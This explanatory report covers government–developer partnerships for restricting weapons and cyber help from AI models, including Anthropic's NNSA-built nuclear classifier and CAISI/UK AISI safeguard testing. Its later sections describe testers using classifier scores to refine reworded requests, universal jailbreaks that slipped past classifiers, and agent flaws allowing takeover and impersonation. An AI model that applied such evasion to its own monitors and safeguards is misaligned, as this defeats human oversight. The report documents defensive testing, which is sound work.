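# How governments and AI developers work together to restrict dangerous content: nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber

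## What is being restricted, and who works with whom

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies that build large AI models try to keep those models from helping anyone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or break into computer systems. Since 2023, governments, mainly those of the United States and the United Kingdom, have helped with this work. Their specialists test models before release, advise companies on the early signs of weapons work, and check whether the companies' safeguards detect those signs. Almost all of this cooperation is voluntary, and much of it is secret.

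Developers and governments each have information the other lacks. A developer can see, directly or through software, what people ask its model, but few of its staff could tell which answer about reactor fuel would advance a bomb project and which is in any undergraduate textbook. The agency responsible for a country's nuclear weapons can tell the difference, but it cannot see the conversations and is not allowed to publish much of what it knows. Anthropic, describing its work with the US nuclear weapons agency, wrote that bridging this gap was harder than the engineering. The agency had to keep secrets, and the company had to protect its users' data.

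### Knowledge with two uses

Putting whole subjects off limits fails because the knowledge in question is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. An engineering student might ask a model why control rods slow the chain reaction in a power plant. The answer belongs in any course on nuclear energy, but it rests on the same physics as a weapon. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Madhu Sehwag of the data and testing company Scale AI gave protein synthesis as an example from biology, since a laboratory can follow the same process to make a useful material or a harmful one. Software may be the clearest case. If a model lists the flaws in a hospital's booking system, a technician can use the list to repair them and an extortionist can use it to break in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review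 of Frontier AI Models* reported mounting concern about models that can find and exploit such flaws at scale, above all Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Governments have faced this difficulty before. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compares current US policy on advanced models with the treatment of sensors, lasers and avionics under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. The comparison is only partly useful, because the sensitive item from a chat model is a paragraph of text, and millions of people ask it questions, most without giving a reason. Officials can look up the named buyer of an exported laser.

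Companies and agencies try to restrict a kind of help more than a topic. Specialists call it uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. A fact anyone can find in a library gives little uplift even when it sounds alarming, while patient advice on why an experiment keeps failing may give a great deal even though none of it is secret. Agencies have not yet settled how to measure uplift. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, published a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026) only on 24 November 2026, open for comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the official term for AI in US agencies since President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) that September.

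### Safeguards, and two meanings of "classified"

A developer's safeguards are the measures it puts around a model to prevent misuse. The most familiar is training the model to refuse certain requests, which is unreliable on its own. Scale tested about 30 leading models on 600 chemistry questions with ambiguous uses. FedScoop reported that the models answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dual-use, and did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. These are Scale's own figures, and testing models is part of its business, but they suggest why developers do not rely on refusal alone.

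Many developers therefore add a classifier, a second AI system that monitors the first. It reads a conversation or text and labels it, here as concerning or benign. Anthropic likens it to an email spam filter. The developer has to decide whether a "concerning" label blocks the answer, sends the conversation to a reviewer, or counts towards a ban on the account. The developer also has to make the classifier loose enough that students can get help with nuclear engineering coursework, but strict enough to stop people with bad intentions from getting the help they want.

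Other safeguards extend beyond a single conversation. Developers monitor how people use a model over time, since a pattern may show only across many exchanges. Under trusted access, a developer vets certain users and gives them capabilities that it withholds from the public. Anthropic does this in Project Glasswing, which lets selected partners use Mythos to scan critical software for vulnerabilities.

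To check whether the restrictions work, both companies and governments rely on red-teaming, in which testers act as a misuser would and try to get dangerous help. Government testers often want a model without its safeguards, because they learn very little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got around it. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing whether the safeguards hold requires a separate test with them switched on.

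The word "classify" has two meanings in this field. Computer scientists use it to mean sorting into categories, and a classifier is a program that sorts. Officials use it to mean secrecy classification, a government's legal marking of information as secret. Both meanings came up in one project, in which the US nuclear weapons agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for its nuclear classifier and had to write the list at a level of secrecy classification that the company's staff could see. In the "classified benchmarking process" that Trump ordered in June 2026 to measure the hacking skills of AI models, "classified" means secret.

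### The agencies and the industry body

AI developers can more easily tell which US agency to ask about nuclear weapons than about the other fields. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear stockpile and works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and materials. Its laboratories include Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, which CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* names among the labs already using AI in their research. According to the Department of Energy's *AI*, the NNSA leads the US government's testing of frontier models (the most capable ones that companies have built) for nuclear and radiological risk. The department also coordinates assessments of chemical and biological threats across government, but it does not claim the same lead there.

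For most other purposes, a company's first contact is a centre inside NIST. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, judged that the centre's core work stayed largely the same after the 2025 change. Its strength is measurement rather than weapons secrets. In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST names cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the centre's concerns, but not nuclear weapons, and says the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations. Edwards reports that the agreements of May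 2026 also support tests in secret settings and let evaluators from other agencies take part through a joint taskforce called TRAINS. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is one of several bodies with expertise in cyber security. It collects foreign communications and defends sensitive government systems, so it has reason to know how states break into networks. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has the NSA's director decide which AI models are "covered frontier models", meaning models that pass a secret threshold of cyber capability. The agency may want access to more than these models, as *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) suggests. The article notes that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the government's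 voluntary testing programme.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, works with the people who keep systems running. Trump's order put it in charge of directives for civilian federal networks and instructed it to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These agencies sometimes publish together, as in October 2026, when NSA (2026) announced guidance written with CAISSI, CISA and others on incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that their users did not intend. This is a related problem, but the fault lies with the system rather than with a user who wants a weapon.

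Britain's counterpart to CAISI is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which also originally had "Safety" in its name. It tests frontier models, and according to NIST, the British and American institutes jointly tested a model before its release. The Frontier Model Forum is the industry body for frontier developers. Anthropic said it would share its approach to the nuclear classifier there, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA.

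### Collaboration, licensing, procurement and audit

The collaboration described here is voluntary for both parties. The developer gives a government agency access to a model or its safeguards, and the agency contributes expert knowledge that the developer lacks. Together they decide what content the model should not provide and test whether the safeguards block that content. People easily confuse this collaboration with three other dealings between governments and AI companies.

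The United States has no licensing system that requires companies to get official permission before releasing an AI model. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give agencies access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Under section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Developers may decline, but the order's text alone is not enough to judge how free that choice is in practice. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, which may make other developers feel less free to decline.

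When a military or intelligence service buys AI, the government is a customer, and it often wants fewer limits on the product. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. He also told them to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially alter a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The government's role as a customer can conflict with its role as a testing partner. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. By May, the same company had renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI. The two roles still have some overlap, because the memorandum also calls for partnerships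 with willing companies, which may include joint red-teaming, to protect American AI technology from theft and attack.

An auditor is valuable because it had no part in the work it examines. Leading AI companies accepted this principle in September 2026, when they signed voluntary commitments at the White House that included independent external audits, as TechRadar noted in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The NNSA, by contrast, helped build the Anthropic classifier that it checked. It supplied the risk indicators, a list of signs experts use to tell that a conversation may concern weapons development, and then checked the classifier's results. This is a sensible way to build a safeguard, but the NNSA's involvement makes it a weak certifier. Outsiders can do little to make up for this weakness. The Congressional Research Service points out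 that the early testing agreements did not provide for public transparency, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September 2026 that the White House had not released the voluntary framework it finalised in August.

### Beginnings, 2023 to 2024

The cooperation began in July 2023, when leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models before release, including for biological and cyber risks. President Biden issued *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October (Federal Register, 2023), and the AI Safety Institute dates from the same year. The first formal testing agreements came in 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The nuclear work began separately in April 2024, when NNSA specialists started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet. *Anthropic, feds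 test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (Axios, 2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. A presidential memorandum later that year directed the NNSA to develop rapid, systematic testing of models for nuclear and radiological risk, using both secret and open tests. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 and replaced the memorandum in June 2026, but the testing continued under him. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a classifier.

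## The nuclear classifier built by Anthropic and the NNSA

The classifier flags conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, that look like work on a nuclear weapon. Anthropic announced it in August 2025, about sixteen months after NNSA specialists first tested Claude.

### From red-teaming to a list of warning signs

The red-teaming began as a pilot. NNSA staff tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Axios reported in November 2024 that the pilot would run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, but it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

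After a year of this, the NNSA's specialists had a good idea of how a conversation with a chatbot might turn towards weapons development. They compiled the list of risk indicators to distinguish such conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

Much of what they know about weapons is secret by law, but they could share this list with Anthropic because a warning sign can be less sensitive than the reason for it. For example, a museum can ask its guards to report anyone who photographs the hinges of a display case without telling them what is wrong with the hinges. The guards still learn that the hinges matter. Similarly, a more exact list of nuclear indicators makes for a better classifier but reveals more about which steps the agency considers critical.

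Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier that could pick out concerning queries in real time.

### Testing without either side's data

Anthropic checked the classifier with synthetic prompts, which are test questions that someone writes or generates for the purpose. This avoided two problems. If weapons specialists had marked the classifier's mistakes on real conversations, Anthropic would have had to show a government agency what its users had written. The most probing questions might have revealed secrets if the NNSA had written the whole test from its own knowledge.

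The NNSA gave Anthropic some example prompts. Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign, so it knew which label each should receive. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose specialists checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic revised its approach in response to their comments, and the two sides repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

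Because the prompts were invented, the specialists could tell Anthropic that a label was wrong without reading anything users had written. They could also avoid disclosing the underlying physics, since labeling a prompt "harmful" or "benign" reveals far less than explaining why.

Prompts modelled on the NNSA's examples mainly test whether the classifier recognises the kinds of conversation the agency had already thought of. Someone who wanted a weapon would probably disguise their purpose or spread their questions over several weeks. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem, writing that its synthetic data consisted of clear examples and that real traffic proved "more complex and surprising".

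The repeated revisions may also have inflated the score. If Anthropic reused the same prompts in each round, the final result partly measures how well it had fixed errors on those prompts. Anthropic describes them as an evaluation set, but Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that the company used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. Any overlap between the training and test prompts would make the published figures too optimistic. Anthropic called the testing preliminary.

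### What the test figures show

In the test, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

The classifier's only errors were therefore the 5.2% of concerning prompts that it passed as benign. Axios first reported that the classifier had mislabelled harmless conversations as harmful, but later corrected its story. The difference is important because a missed conversation may help someone who is building a weapon, while a false flag affects a student or a radiologist.

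Anthropic led its announcement with the accuracy figure, but that is the least informative of the three because it depends on the mix of prompts. It does let a reader work out what the mix was. Since every error was a missed concerning prompt, the overall error rate of 3.8% must equal 5.2% of the concerning share:

concerning share = 3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 73%

Out of 300 prompts, then, about 220 were concerning and about 80 were benign. The whole-number counts narrow the range further. If the total was between 301 and 337, the rounded percentages fit only twelve misses in a set of 312 to 319 prompts, of which 79 to 90 were benign. A program that flagged every prompt in such a set would have been right about 73% of the time.

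The claim of zero false positives rests on roughly eighty benign prompts. A classifier that wrongly flags about 3.7% of benign nuclear conversations, or one in 27, would still have a 5% chance of passing 80 independent benign prompts without a false flag (0.963^80 ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95% standard, the test therefore cannot rule out a false-positive rate that high. Eighty prompts are too few to support Anthropic's statement that the result suggested the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

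The detection rate is more certain, with a 95% interval of about 91% to 97%, because there were nearly three times as many concerning prompts as benign ones. But both calculations make the test look more informative than it is, because they treat the prompts as a random sample of real conversations. The benign prompts were clear examples, and a classifier is most likely to make mistakes on unclear ones.

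### Rare conversations and false alarms

The classifier's precision, meaning the share of flagged conversations that really are concerning, was 100% in the test but could be very low in use. Precision depends partly on how common concerning conversations are. Almost three in four of the test prompts were concerning. In real traffic, Anthropic says, nuclear conversations of any kind are rare, and presumably few of those have anything to do with building a weapon. When concerning conversations are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags even if the false-positive rate is a fraction of a percent.

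Suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations are concerning and that the classifier's false-positive rate is 0.1%, which is far lower than a test with eighty prompts could establish. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless conversations. Its precision would be 95 out of 10,095, or just under 1%, so a reviewer would have to open more than a hundred harmless conversations for each concerning one. Accuracy is a poor guide here, because the classifier would be 99.9% accurate, while a program that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate.

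In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and p the share of conversations that are concerning:

precision = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

The table keeps the assumed 10 million conversations, 100 of them concerning, and varies only the false-positive rate.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Concerning conversations caught | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
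| 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

For about half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only one in 100,000 benign conversations. To demonstrate a rate that low, Anthropic would have needed to test around 300,000 benign prompts without a single false flag. Raising the detection rate from 94.8% to 100% would hardly change the last column.

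The example may overstate the number of false flags, because it applies one false-positive rate to all conversations, and a classifier built to spot nuclear weapons work should almost never flag a request for a recipe. Suppose instead that one conversation in a thousand touches on nuclear matters, including all 100 concerning ones, and that the classifier makes false flags only within that group, at the 3.7% limit worked out above. The 9,900 benign nuclear conversations then produce about 370 false flags. Roughly one flag in five is correct, and a small team could manage the workload.

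Outsiders cannot tell from the published figures which of these pictures is closer to the truth, but Anthropic can, at least roughly, from the share of traffic that the classifier flags. When concerning conversations are very rare, nearly all flags are false, so that share is close to the false-positive rate. Anthropic reported that the classifier "still performed well" on real traffic, but gave no count of flags with that statement. That count would have been more useful than the accuracy figure.

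### The second stage

Low precision is tolerable in a first filter if a later stage can sort the results efficiently. Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its existing safeguards, and has described one case in which a second stage corrected the first. The second stage, hierarchical summarization, condenses individual conversations and then examines many of them together, so the system assesses a flagged conversation alongside others.

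During the trial, events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news. People asked Claude about these events, and the classifier flagged some of the conversations. This may have happened because a question about how close a country is to building a bomb uses much the same words whether the person asking is following the news or has worse intentions. When the flagged conversations went through hierarchical summarization, the extra context showed that they were harmless discussions of current events.

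In the first example, if this second stage cleared 99% of the 10,000 false flags and kept all 95 correct ones, precision would rise from under 1% to about 49%. Those rates are also assumed, and Anthropic describes only one case, which isn't enough to estimate them. The second stage might also clear a correct flag. If a summary covers hundreds of people asking about the same headlines, someone with harmful intent who asks similar questions that week could be mistaken for another curious reader.

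The news episode also shows that false flags arrive in bursts. A classifier might produce few false flags for months and then a year's worth in a week, when reviewers have the least time for each one. The people who write test prompts cannot predict which news event will cause a burst.

Anthropic's evidence that the classifier works on live traffic includes an accidental test. Members of its red team, who did not know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged them. This was a fair blind test of the deployed system, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier would catch real misusers, who have good reason to sound innocent. Anthropic also did not report how many prompts the red team sent or whether the classifier missed any, and its only example of a correct detection involved prompts from its own staff.

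### Does the model know anything dangerous?

The classifier can recognise a conversation about building a weapon, but there is very little public evidence on whether Claude could help someone build one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of the model, Anthropic wrote that it runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own. It relies on the NNSA for them and does not publish the results. The card has one paragraph on nuclear tests, compared with about a dozen pages on biological ones. To protect sensitive information, the NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, so even the company may not know in detail what its model gets right.

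Some critics think developers and officials have assumed the danger rather than shown it. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on military uses of commercial AI models, objects to the policy debate's focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It calls this focus hypothetical and narrow, and argues that it has crowded out discussion of what armed forces already do with AI, such as surveillance and target selection. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the field of AI safety has borrowed the language of safety engineering, including "verification and validation", to justify uncheckable claims about AI capabilities.

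Both papers came out before the classifier, but their general argument applies here. Anthropic wrote that the NNSA "validated" the classifier's scores. In engineering, validating a system usually means showing that it does its job under the conditions in which people will use it. The agency's specialists had only confirmed that the labels on a few hundred invented prompts were correct. The test results also cannot show that Claude would teach people to make bombs without the classifier, though a reader could easily conclude this on hearing that a nuclear weapons agency helped build it. A classifier can recognise a dangerous question even if the model has no useful answer to it.

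The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also raised doubts. In 2025 it held a series of workshops on nuclear security with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. According to its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), the main obstacle for a malicious actor is obtaining high-quality nuclear material, rather than hazardous knowledge. A chatbot cannot supply this material. The strictest international protection category starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 enriched to 20% or more. The Forum suggested that it may make more sense to focus on testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites than on AI capabilities.

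The workshop experts did see ways AI might help a thief or saboteur. A model could piece together public information about a plant's layout and suppliers, help refine a plan of attack, or write convincing messages to deceive the staff. Conversations about these tasks might contain no weapons physics. Anthropic describes the NNSA's list as a guide to conversations about nuclear weapons development, so a classifier built from it could well miss someone planning to steal nuclear material.

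The Forum's finding does not settle the matter, because its workshops deliberately excluded weapons development. The experts had pointed out that progress on that subject is hard without extensive nuclear expertise and access to secret information. Much of the disagreement also comes from imagining different users, because the value of knowledge depends on who receives it. A good weapon design is useless to a small group with no plutonium, but it might save a government that already runs an enrichment plant time and failed experiments. Anthropic had such governments in mind when it set its higher threshold for these weapons, which concerned substantial help to state programmes with moderate resources.

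Anthropic wrote that as models become more capable, it needs to watch whether they could give users dangerous technical knowledge, so its case for the classifier does not depend on what Claude can do today. This reasoning favours building the classifier early, because the work with the NNSA took more than a year and a new model can arrive in a few months. A serious attempt to build a weapon is also arguably worth knowing about even if the model's answers are useless. These arguments reasonably support an experimental monitor on part of the traffic, but they are weaker grounds for blocking answers or banning accounts, where false flags do users more harm and the size of the danger matters more.

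### Nuclear risk in Anthropic's later system cards

The Opus 4.6 card of February 2026 still applied the same capability thresholds to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one group. This had changed by May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8. That model's *System Card* (2026) lists chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment as the areas assessed under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for handling catastrophic risks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, sets two weapons thresholds, which cover known and novel chemical or biological weapons, and has no nuclear heading in its table of contents. Anthropic also summarised its decision to release Claude Sonnet 5.5 in terms of chemical and biological protections.

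Anthropic writes its system cards around the thresholds in its policy, and the weapons thresholds in the Opus 5 card cover only chemical and biological weapons. The NNSA may still be testing Claude, and Anthropic may still be running the classifier, which doesn't require measuring each new model against a nuclear threshold. But these later cards give readers even less information about nuclear risk than the single paragraph in February did.

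The partnership may also be at risk for political reasons. Salem (2026) reported in March, in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology. An NNSA spokesperson said that the Department of Energy was reviewing all existing contracts and uses of it. The NNSA has to use Claude to red-team it, so the review could have covered that work. The classifier is less at risk because Anthropic runs it on its own traffic. But without the NNSA, the company would have to rely on the indicators it already had, and nobody with access to weapons secrets would check whether they still suited newer models.

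The joint development may have ended before any of this. When Anthropic announced a wider partnership with the Department of Energy under the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science, it listed the classifier among their past projects.

### Other developers

Anthropic offered to share the method through the Frontier Model Forum, hoping this would make the partnership a blueprint for other companies. A spokesperson told FedScoop that these companies could easily implement the tool.

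With the NNSA's agreement, a second company could probably start from the existing indicators and example prompts and skip much of the year of red-teaming. It would still need a system for monitoring its own traffic, a second stage to deal with false flags, and people to review what remained. It would also have to test the classifier again, because the precision could be very different with its own users. A company whose customers are mostly programmers will see a different mix of nuclear questions from one with millions of students.

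There is little evidence that anyone has taken up the offer. In its January 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum mentioned classifiers as one possible safeguard and linked to Anthropic's work as the example, but named no other company that had built one with the NNSA. The absence of other names is weak evidence against adoption, since a developer might prefer not to disclose what it monitors.

OpenAI had earlier taken a different approach to nuclear risk. Before releasing its o1 model, it brought in nine specialists in radiological and nuclear weapons to probe a version not trained to refuse dangerous requests. A senior member of OpenAI's national security team found the specialists, and the company screened them for relevant experience in industry and government. They then studied the company's risk thresholds and took a 20-question screening test. Unlike the classifier, this kind of exercise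 examines what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, but it doesn't help the company detect such a person.

A developer can hire its own specialists instead of depending on a government agency, but former officials are still bound by secrecy rules and cannot freely tell a company what they know. The Forum has listed nuclear evaluations that use no sensitive or secret information as possible future work. These would at least let companies without an NNSA partnership compare their models on the same questions.

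## The legal forms of these partnerships and what each side gives

A developer without an NNSA partnership can still have government specialists test its models for chemical, biological and cyber risks by signing an agreement with CAISI. The government has not published these agreements, so outsiders know their terms only from announcements, a few lines in a NIST slide presentation, and what Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen to disclose about the work.

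Governments and developers also work together under purchase contracts or cooperative research agreements, and sometimes with no formal agreement. Congress set the main terms of cooperative research agreements by statute. The form affects who may publish the results and how easily either side can leave.

### The voluntary testing agreement

CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced its first two testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which records what two parties intend to do together. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. If so, no court could use them to force a company to hand over a model or the institute to test one.

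Under the agreements described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, companies would give the institute access to major new models. The institute, working with its British counterpart, would suggest safety improvements in return, and both sides would research ways to measure and reduce risks. The announcement does not specify which models count as "major", how long before a release testing would start, or whether a company would have to wait for the results.

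A slide that NIST (2026) showed its advisory committee in March gives more detail about CAISI's memoranda. CAISI shares its results confidentially so that developers can improve their safeguards and evaluators can improve their methods. The developer waives its terms of service so that CAISI's staff can look for security problems and try to jailbreak the model, meaning to get past its safeguards with specially worded requests. CAISI needs this waiver because a developer's terms usually forbid customers to do this, and its monitoring system may close the account of anyone who keeps trying.

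The rules on who owns the results are not public. Ownership may matter little, since US law gives no copyright in reports that federal employees write as part of their jobs. Confidentiality matters more, and a developer has some protection even if its memorandum is not binding. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold such information when a company has supplied it. It is less clear whether CAISI's own test scores are protected, because the agency produced them.

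On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier agreements, and Tom's Hardware wrote that every major American frontier developer was now taking part. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the renegotiated versions reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan, the administration's strategy of July 2025. NIST did not list the clauses that had changed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in the same month the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements, without explanation.

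The agreements support testing in secret facilities, where specialists can ask a model weapons questions that they could not send to a company's ordinary servers. This testing is especially useful when the developer has also reduced or removed the model's safeguards.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on advanced models that developers had not yet released. The total may also include evaluations done after release, and NIST did not give the share of each. It also did not mention any case in which a result had delayed or changed a release. The figure therefore shows that CAISI had regular access, but not how much difference the tests made.

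Either side can apparently end these partnerships. While the administration was considering a review system for frontier models, Lawfare found that existing law would support a voluntary testing period, but it was unclear what authority the president would have to make vetting mandatory. Executive Order 14409 also relies on voluntary access. The government's commitment is no firmer than the companies', because CAISI has no permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. A future commerce secretary could probably close CAISI without asking Congress.

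### Who sees the results

CAISI brings in other agencies through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members in November 2024: the National Institutes of Health and parts of the defence, energy and homeland security departments, including the NSA, CISA and ten Department of Energy laboratories. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part.

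The members jointly develop tests, assess risks and carry out red-teaming in areas including nuclear and radiological security, chemistry, biology and cyber security. A developer that signs an agreement with CAISI can therefore reach specialists at other agencies without negotiating separately with each one.

Although the results are described as confidential, one of the taskforce's goals, according to NIST's slides, is to distribute findings to national security agencies for use in their own missions. If CAISI finds that a model is unusually good at breaking into networks, the developer may want to reduce that risk, but an intelligence agency such as the NSA may want to use the capability. The terms that determine whether a developer can limit how agencies use the findings are not public.

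The public sees much less. In June 2026, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, which Gizmodo relayed in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In a letter released at the end of that month, Senator Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre, by then called CAISSI and without a permanent head, had stopped publishing its research. These accounts suggest that the administration can stop publication regardless of what the scientists and developers want.

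CAISI does not need an agreement to test an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The assessments of Chinese models that NIST lists on the centre's website include one of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. CAISI presumably owes such developers no confidentiality, but the pause seems to have affected this work too. In an August letter to the Commerce Department about Chinese models, the congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI no longer published some of its results. The letter also quoted a July evaluation by CAISI and UK AISI, so at least some findings had become public despite the pause. That evaluation found that the safeguards of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

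### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of the testing

The most detailed accounts of what developers hand over come from the developers themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI each published one on 12 September 2025.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a relationship that began with consultations and grew into ongoing tests at several stages of model development. Much of the work concerned Constitutional Classifiers, the system Anthropic uses to detect and stop jailbreaks. CAISI and AISI tested several versions of it, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before Anthropic released those models.

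Anthropic gave testers models with protection ranging from none to the full set of safeguards. They could work out an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against increasingly strong defences. The unprotected models also let them measure how harmful an answer would be if the safeguards failed.

The testers also received documents on the design of the safeguards, the weaknesses Anthropic already knew about, and its detailed content policy. The policy included specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. Without it, a tester who got an alarming answer might not know whether a safeguard had failed or Anthropic had meant to allow the answer.

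They could also see the classifiers' scores, whereas an ordinary user learns only whether the model answered. Suppose a classifier blocks anything scoring above 0.5, and a tester rewords a question and sees its score fall from 0.9 to 0.6. The question is still blocked, but the tester knows that the change helped and can look for a weakness by making similar changes. During the most important phases, Anthropic and the institutes were in contact every day and held frequent technical discussions.

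The testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests so that the classifiers missed them. Some were universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses and improved its detection to address others. It decided that patching one of them would stop only that particular attack, so it restructured the safeguards to address the underlying problem. When it published the account, it was still using another universal jailbreak to improve its defences.

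OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI provided prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, and training its classifiers further.

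That July, CAISI staff working with OpenAI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could access and impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, which shows how quickly a developer can act on a government report. But fixing a software flaw is probably easier than training a classifier to recognise a new disguise.

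With so much access, the testers could find weaknesses that someone actually misusing the system would probably miss. OpenAI had also switched off its system for banning accounts. OpenAI reports that, in UK AISI's view, the safeguards became substantially stronger, and by the end developing a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably flag anyone developing such an attack and eventually lead to a ban. The many warnings make that a reasonable inference, but this part of the work did not test whether the ban would come in time, because account bans were switched off.

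Both companies were describing their own products, and neither gave success rates for the attacks before and after the repairs. NIST credited the work with concrete security improvements, and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* welcomed it, but both directed readers to the companies' posts for the details. Companies have good reasons to keep a working attack secret, but success rates would reveal much less and would let outsiders judge the size of the improvement.

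### The cooperative research and development agreement

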